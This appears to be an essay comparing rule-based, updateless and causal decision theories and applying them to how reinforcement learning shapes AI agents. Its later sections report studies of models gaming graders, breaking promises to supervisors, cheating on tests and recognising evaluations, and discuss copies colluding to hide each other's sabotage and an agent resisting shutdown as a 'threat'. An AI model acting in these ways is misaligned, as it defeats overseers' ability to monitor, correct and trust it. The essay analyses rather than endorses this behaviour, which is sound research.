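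MacAskill thinks this is a general problem for FDT. He imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so an FDT agent should treat her prediction as a mere correlation and take both boxes, as a CDT agent would. He argues that most realistic ways of predicting people are like this. Defenders could accept that conclusion, as the researcher Abram Demski suggested to him, but MacAskill replies that FDT would then lose much of its motivation. It would also apply less to everyday bargaining, where people judge each other by reputation and manner. Aumann's theory doesn't have this problem, because a reputation for refusing low offers can benefit someone however other people learn of it.

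The two approaches share a weakness, however. Aumann has to specify the class of situations a rule is supposed to be best for, and UDT needs a prior. In *Coherent Care*, Demski concedes that needing a prior is a real disadvantage, since a CDT agent can choose using only its current beliefs. Which policy is best ex ante depends on the prior. For example, an agent whose prior gave heads a probability of 0.5% would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, because the expected gain from paying, 0.005 × $10,000 = $50, is less than the expected loss, 0.995 × $100 = $99.50.

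### The absent-minded driver

Aumann and Wei Dai have both written about a puzzle in which a plan seems to stop being optimal once someone starts to carry it out. The puzzle comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver will come to two intersections. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The intersections look identical, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one, so he needs a single policy for both, which may involve choosing at random.

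If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p². This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3.

When he reaches an intersection, he may be tempted to reconsider the plan. A driver who follows it always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times out of three, so he should think he is at the first with probability 3/5. If he could now reset p, the probability of continuing, for this intersection and any later one, he would choose 1/3. But he would reason the same way at every intersection. The only policy he would never want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9, a figure *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) also reports. That policy has an expected payoff of only about 1.19.

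Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no paradox. In their view, the driver controls only what he does at the intersection where he is, so he should treat his choice at the other one as fixed. Suppose he continues there with probability 2/3, as planned:

- **Continuing now** is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2 if he is at the first intersection and 1 if he is at the second, an average of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.
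- **Exiting now** is worth 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, an average of 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. At any other p, they would differ. If he continued less often at the other intersection, he would do better to continue now, and if he continued more often, he would do better to exit.

Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded. They asked why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he knows he may soon face an identical intersection. This is close to the intuition behind FDT that someone who reasons the same way twice will reach the same conclusion twice.

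Wei Dai (2009), in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asked why the driver doesn't just remember the best plan, or work it out again, and follow it. That is essentially what a UDT agent does in this problem, and it never needs to estimate the probability of being at the first intersection. Wei Dai also pointed out drawbacks of the act-level test, one of which is that no policy passes it if the driver can't randomize. His best plan is then always to continue, which is worth 1, but a driver who treats his choice at the other intersection as fixed would think himself equally likely to be at either intersection and expect ½ × 4 = 2 from exiting. Always exiting also fails, because the driver would know that he was at the first intersection and could get 4 by continuing and then exiting at the second.

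Both the best plan and a worse one can pass the test. Suppose the payoffs are instead 1 for exiting at the first intersection, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for driving past both. The best plan is always to continue, which is worth 2. But a driver who expects himself to exit at every intersection knows that he must be at the first. Exiting there gives him 1, while continuing would take him to the second intersection, where he would exit and get 0, so he exits. Act-level reasoning can keep an agent on a worse policy whenever switching to a better one helps only if the agent switches at every decision point.

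Aumann and colleagues answered that the driver can coordinate his two choices at the planning stage, before he sets out. A driver who has done so will stick to the best plan, so Aumann and his colleagues disagree with Wei Dai only about a driver who has no plan to remember. As with many of Aumann's rules, the driver's policy has to be coarse because he can't tell the intersections apart. But Aumann defends this policy by showing that each act is optimal given the others, which he doesn't claim about rejecting 20 marks in the ultimatum game.

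### When the costly case arrives

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused rule-utilitarians of rule-worship. He argued that if a rule is meant to promote welfare, it is irrational to follow it when you know that breaking it would promote welfare better. Rule-utilitarians can reply that people misjudge individual cases, but that defence doesn't apply when someone has judged a case correctly. UDT has a stronger reply, at least in counterfactual mugging, because an agent that would make an exception and refuse to pay doesn't get the $10,000 if the coin lands the other way. Aumann doesn't have to answer the charge, since he isn't giving advice.

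MacAskill tests that kind of reply with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and put nothing there otherwise. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She is long dead, and the agent is alone in the universe and will never be predicted again. She left a note saying she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left, and taking Left means burning to death. An FDT agent takes Left anyway. MacAskill thinks that, under any plausible theory, an agent who is certain of the outcomes must choose the option with the best one, which here is Right.

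Defenders reply that Bomb describes only the one case in a trillion trillion that goes badly. An agent who would take Right pays $100 almost every time, while one who would take Left almost always pays nothing. Judged in advance, Left is the better policy unless burning to death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as losing $100. This arithmetic is correct but doesn't settle the dispute, because MacAskill denies that an agent who can see the bomb should still choose by those odds.

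One way to reconcile the theories is to say that they answer different questions, with UDT identifying the best policy and CDT the best act. MacAskill compares this to chess, where checkmate determines who wins but players do better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Demski rejects this reconciliation. He thinks we should judge a decision procedure as an engineer would, by putting it into a problem and seeing how well it does on average. He also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't make those decisions undermine each other.

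Elias Schmied offers another compromise in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. He suggests that people can agree with CDT about which act is rational and still resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. In a version of Bomb, his agent takes Left out of loyalty to its past self, while wishing it could do otherwise. Schmied considers it an empirical question whether a human could do this.

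His agent resembles what philosophers call a resolute agent. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) defines such an agent as one that evaluates whole plans when it adopts them and then carries out the one it adopted, even if deviating would later yield a better outcome. Resolute and updateless agents often behave alike, but a resolute agent keeps to an earlier plan, while an updateless agent follows the policy that was best by its prior, whether or not it ever adopted one. If neither had thought about counterfactual mugging before the coin landed, the resolute agent would have no plan to keep, but a UDT agent would still pay.

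Even a resolute agent does not always have a reason to comply with a contract. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* applies resoluteness to contracts in which one side accepts first and the other then decides whether to comply. A resolute agent complies if the partner would have refused an agent that planned to exploit it. If the partner would have accepted anyway, planning to exploit the partner is at least as good for the agent as planning to comply.

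The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice, was closer to Aumann in one respect. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he defended following plans partly because it saves scarce resources. But a resolute agent must have chosen the plan, whereas Aumann's responder never chose a rule.

### Did evolution change values instead?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, agrees that some supposedly irrational choices have advantages, but he doesn't think they call for a new decision theory. In one of his examples, a blackmail victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 once, and knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because agents who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the blackmail has already happened. Defenders of FDT can give the same ex ante reply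 as in Bomb, and Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

He also doubts that FDT agents do better overall, since someone might punish agents for using FDT. Yudkowsky responds by restricting the comparison to fair problems, in which payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do after any observation. This excludes cases where an agent is punished for its theory regardless of its behaviour.

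Another of Schwarz's cases is harder to dismiss. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his place would stay childless and be happier. A defender of FDT could reply that the man himself prefers existing miserably to the likely alternative of never having been born. But this reply requires him to treat his own existence as still at stake, which Schwarz finds absurd.

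Schwarz's more technical objection is that FDT requires agents to suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give, which is mathematically impossible. In ordinary logic anything follows from an impossibility, so it is unclear what the agent should expect under that supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as an open problem. Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which involves no impossibility. This change would also bring FDT closer to Aumann's theory, which is about what kinds of agents do well.

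Schwarz's own explanation is that evolution may have changed what people want without changing how they choose. He imagines two prisoners, one a clone of the other. Each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But if she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, staying silent is never worse for her and is better whenever the clone stays silent too. Similarly, someone who is proud enough would rather expose a blackmailer than pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave that person alone.

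A direct rival to Aumann's account of the ultimatum game treats pride as one of the things the responder values, not just the mechanism behind a rule. Turning down 20 marks can then be act-rational, since the satisfaction of refusing may be worth more than the money. Both accounts predict that people will reject an insulting offer even from a proposer who could not have anticipated the rejection, whereas a UDT agent who cared only about money would accept.

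One way to tell them apart would be to let responders reconsider after telling them that nobody would ever learn their answer. Responders who were following a misapplied habit should then be more willing to take the money, but those who value their pride would have no reason to change their minds.

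## Do AI agents optimize acts or policies?

It is hard to tell whether people refuse low offers in the ultimatum game out of habit or pride, partly because nobody observed how the behaviour arose. AI developers control the process that shapes their agents and can save copies at every stage. They can therefore study separately what training selects, how the trained model reasons, and whether it does what they asked. The answers may differ. For example, training might select a general policy of working out the best act each time.

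### Training as selection of policies

Developers train many AI agents partly by reinforcement learning. A language model responds to a prompt, a grader gives the response a score called the reward, and a program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives the objective as the expected reward over training prompts and the model's responses. If p(x) is how often prompt x comes up, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to it, and r(x, y) is the reward, training tries to raise

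J = Σ over x of p(x) × [Σ over y of π(y | x) × r(x, y)]

This is the average payoff of a policy, and Aumann judges rules by a similar average. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training can't perfect each response separately, because an adjustment that improves one also changes others. Training therefore favours ways of responding that score well across many prompts, much as evolution favours rules that work in common cases.

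These habits can fail in new situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies such failures more systematically, with over 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 test environments that differ from the training ones.

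The pattern resembles the one Aumann described, but the cause can be different. His responder keeps a blunt rule because a more discriminating one takes too much effort or because evolution hasn't produced it. If running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward throughout training, the reward doesn't favor either, however easy it would be to tell them apart.

### Why training does not produce an updateless agent

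Reinforcement learning does not always produce updateless agents, even though UDT, like reinforcement learning, looks for the policy with the best average payoff. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) showed that a common kind of learning agent instead estimates the value of each action from experience and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate.

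In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing, and the transparent one holds 5. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability q. The predictor knows q and fills the opaque box with the same probability. Taking one box is then worth 10q on average, and taking both is worth 10q + 5. The agent's overall average is

q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

The best policy, always taking one box, is worth 10. But whatever its current policy, the agent finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. If it keeps exploring and its policy converges, it ends up always taking both, which is worth 5.

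Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent has accurate estimates in the limit and its policy converges, every action it still takes must be optimal given that policy. Philosophers call this kind of policy ratifiable. The condition resembles the test that Aumann, Hart and Perry applied to the absent-minded driver.

Some agents never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent is more likely to be in, and the agent survives only if it is in the other. The best policy is to choose at random with equal probabilities. An agent that nearly always picks the action with the highest estimated value can't do this, so it keeps switching between the cities.

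Language models usually learn by a different method, which adjusts the policy directly, but its standard formula can fail for the same reason. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that the formula assumes the reward doesn't depend explicitly on the model's parameters. In Newcomb's problem the reward does depend on them, because the predictor responds to the policy. Raising q lowers the average payoff at a rate of 5 because the model takes the second box less often, but raises it at a rate of 10 because the predictor fills the opaque box more often, for a net gain at a rate of 5. The standard formula includes only the loss, so it also pushes the model towards taking both boxes.

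Evolution could do better here. If the predictor read each animal individually, one-boxers would earn 10 and two-boxers 5, so one-boxers would spread. The replicator equation compares agents with different policies, while the usual training formula compares different responses from the same policy. A developer who released several models and kept the most successful one would be selecting more like evolution does.

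Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that compares careful and aggressive driving by choosing between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so the comparison may favour careful driving. Once people learn that such cars are always careful, though, they may cut them off more often. The experiment measures the effects of acts but not how people respond to the policy. Bell and colleagues think most real environments are only partly like this, so ordinary methods may still work well in much of what an agent does.

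Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximizes an overseer's score, and finds that its behavior depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to evaluate actions. For example, if the overseer gives high scores for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, even an agent that follows causal decision theory will take one box, because doing so causes the high score.

Researchers have since begun building learning agents that evaluate policies more directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to do so. Its agent allows for rewards that depend on the policy, and is cautious about which probabilities are right. But it handles only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes, which are much simpler than those a language-model agent faces.

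### When local improvement reaches the best policy

An AI agent that starts each session without remembering the last one may be in the position of the absent-minded driver. Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues studied such problems in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), comparing the best policy ex ante with policies that pass a CDT test that, like Aumann, Hart and Perry's, evaluates changes to one act at a time.

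They proved that the policies passing this test are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the problem of maximizing average payoff. Roughly, these are policies from which no small change gives an immediate gain. The best policy always passes, but worse ones can too, and a method that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck at one of them.

In the driver's original problem, the average payoff has a single peak, so small improvements lead to the best policy from any starting point. In the variant that pays 1, 0 and 2, a driver who continues with probability p averages 1 − p + 2p². This average is lowest at p = 1/4, so a learner that makes small improvements ends up always continuing, which is worth 2, if it starts above 1/4, but always exiting, which is worth only 1, if it starts below.

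*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the analysis to several players, including teams whose members can communicate only a little. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) develops algorithms and benchmarks for a single player and proves that even approximating the best policy is hard. Deciding whether some policy reaches a target payoff, or every policy falls short of it by a small fixed margin, is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. Finding a policy that passes the CDT test is a more practical goal for an algorithm, though that policy may be worse than the best one.

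This agreement between act-level reasoning and small improvements to the policy depends on payoffs coming only from acts the agent actually takes. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the policy itself, so the two favor opposite choices.

### Which strategies training favours

If training selects habits by their average success, more varied training should favour general ones. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training episodes in a single environment. A trick that works only there could earn reward in every episode. If the developer instead spreads the episodes evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them could earn reward in only 100 episodes, while a strategy that works everywhere could still earn it in all 10,000. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes this argument informally about AI systems that pursue whatever training selects for.

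Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes a trait more common during training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even when it is very rare at first, if training is varied enough.

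Højmark and colleagues looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of one version on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

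| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, but comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed little. In another experiment, training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

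In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training differs from o3's, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning won't always make a model seek reward.

The o3 results fit the idea that training selects general rules, but the rule "work out what the grader rewards and do it" is unlike "do not be a sucker" because it optimizes each act for reward. If a model can easily tell what each grader rewards, this rule will outperform less flexible habits. Selecting rules can therefore produce a nearly act-rational agent, though with a goal its developers didn't intend. Its behaviour could still go wrong where there is no grader, or where it misjudges what the grader rewards.

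Training can also spread traits that earn no reward themselves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes under selection. In a small simulation, the reward depended only on an action's quality, but some actions also had another trait. That trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. So a habit's spread in training doesn't prove that it raises the average reward, just as the habit of refusing low offers can survive without benefiting the person who refuses.

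### How language models answer Newcomb-like problems

Researchers can use questions about decision theory to test what a model knows and which views it expresses, but the model may act differently. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of such questions and found that models that understood decision theory better tended to favour evidential decision theory (EDT), under which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because agents who do so usually find the million.

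The current benchmark, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, 407 have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 are about issues that decision theorists disagree on, such as whether to take one box. A high score on the first group shows that a model understands the theories, but not that it follows any of them.

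More recent models often express updateless or functional views. When asked directly which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory (FDT) in all 100 answers. They could have learned this view from text about decision theory, so the answers don't show that training made them FDT agents.

Training on a game can push behaviour the other way. Suppose copies of a model play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. When a share c of the copies cooperate, a cooperator averages 2c − 1 and a defector 2c. The group averages c, so it does best when all cooperate. But defectors always average 1 more than cooperators, so training that rewards responses for beating the group average will teach the model to defect.

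This happened to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, when it was trained on 32 prompts describing such games. The training also made it 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. This shows that training a model's behaviour in a game can also change its abstract opinions. The set-up was deliberately simple, so the size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown.

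A model's answers may also depend on what it thinks the questioner wants. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that recognized a test of reward-seeking and sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. Developers who want to know how an agent will act around copies or predictors therefore need to observe it in those situations, preferably without it knowing that it's a test.

### Writing a policy for a thousand senders

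Developers also give their models written guidance, some of which asks them to think in terms of policies. *Claude's Constitution* sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave. Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, the document suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the answer.

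In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people send the same message. An answer benefits 990 of them by b each, and the other 10 each use the answer to cause harm h. Answering everyone is worth 990b − 10h and refusing everyone is worth 0, so answering is the better policy when h is below 99b.

When a model decides whether to answer a message, it is literally choosing a policy. Copies of the model with the same parameters, given the same message and context, have the same probability of answering. The model may answer some senders and refuse others by chance, but it can't answer only the harmless ones unless the message or context distinguishes them.

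Even so, act-level reasoning gives the same result here. A copy that considers only its own conversation should assign a 1% probability to the sender being harmful. Answering is then worth 0.99b − 0.01h, which is positive when h is below 99b. Imagining a thousand senders helps the model account for the rare harmful one, but doesn't require UDT.

The answers can differ if the harm happens only once. Suppose the message asks for a secret, and any of the ten harmful senders would publish it, causing total harm H. Refusing everyone is the better policy when H is more than 990b. But a copy that assumes the others will answer may reason that the secret will be published anyway, so its own answer does no further harm. If every copy reasons like this, they all reveal the secret, however large H is.

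A finer policy can be better than treating all senders alike. Suppose asking about the sender's purpose lets the model refuse 8 of the 10 harmful senders but also leads it to wrongly refuse 90 harmless ones. This policy is worth 900b − 2h. It is better than answering everyone when h is above 11.25b, and better than refusing everyone when h is below 450b. But harmful senders may learn what to say. If all 10 get past the question and the model still refuses the 90 harmless senders, the policy is worth 900b − 10h, which is worse than answering everyone.

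Anthropic's guidance also includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons. Anthropic accepts that following them may sometimes be a mistake, but thinks the reliability is worth it. These prohibitions are closer to Aumann's rules than the thousand-sender exercise is, because Claude should follow them even when it finds a convincing argument for an exception. If Claude's judgement about exceptions is unreliable, or people can manipulate it, a rule without exceptions may do better on average.

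### Should developers build agents that follow CDT?

Even if CDT is the correct theory of rational choice, developers may have reason to build agents that don't use it. Suppose a developer expects a predictor to study her agent before filling the boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is reliable, a one-boxing agent will earn far more on average than a CDT agent. Her choice of design causes the prediction, so according to CDT, she should build the one-boxer.

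CDT and UDT can still differ on what a developer should build. If the predictor has already filled the boxes after studying a leaked copy of her plans, then under CDT she should build an agent that takes both. Under UDT she should still build a one-boxer if the predictor anticipated her design policy. Demski thinks we should judge decision procedures as an engineer would, and anyone who agrees will see less point in separating the best theory from the best design.

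Developers may also have reason to build CDT agents even where they earn less. Suppose a developer asks one copy of a model to check another copy's work for sabotage. If each copy chooses as if its decision also sets the other's, the copies might conclude that they would all do better by covering for one another. A CDT copy treats the other's behaviour as fixed, so it has no such reason to keep quiet if reporting sabotage earns a reward. But CDT copies may fail to cooperate when the developer wants them to, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

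Another approach, based on Schwarz's suggestion about evolution, is to make a CDT agent care about its copy's payoff. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so would cause a better result.

The policy that best serves an agent's goals is not always the one its developer wants. An agent that never gives in to threats is harder to blackmail, but it might also resist correction if it treats possible shutdown as a threat. A developer who wants the agent to accept correction may prefer one that gives in, even if a reputation for refusing would better serve the agent's goals.
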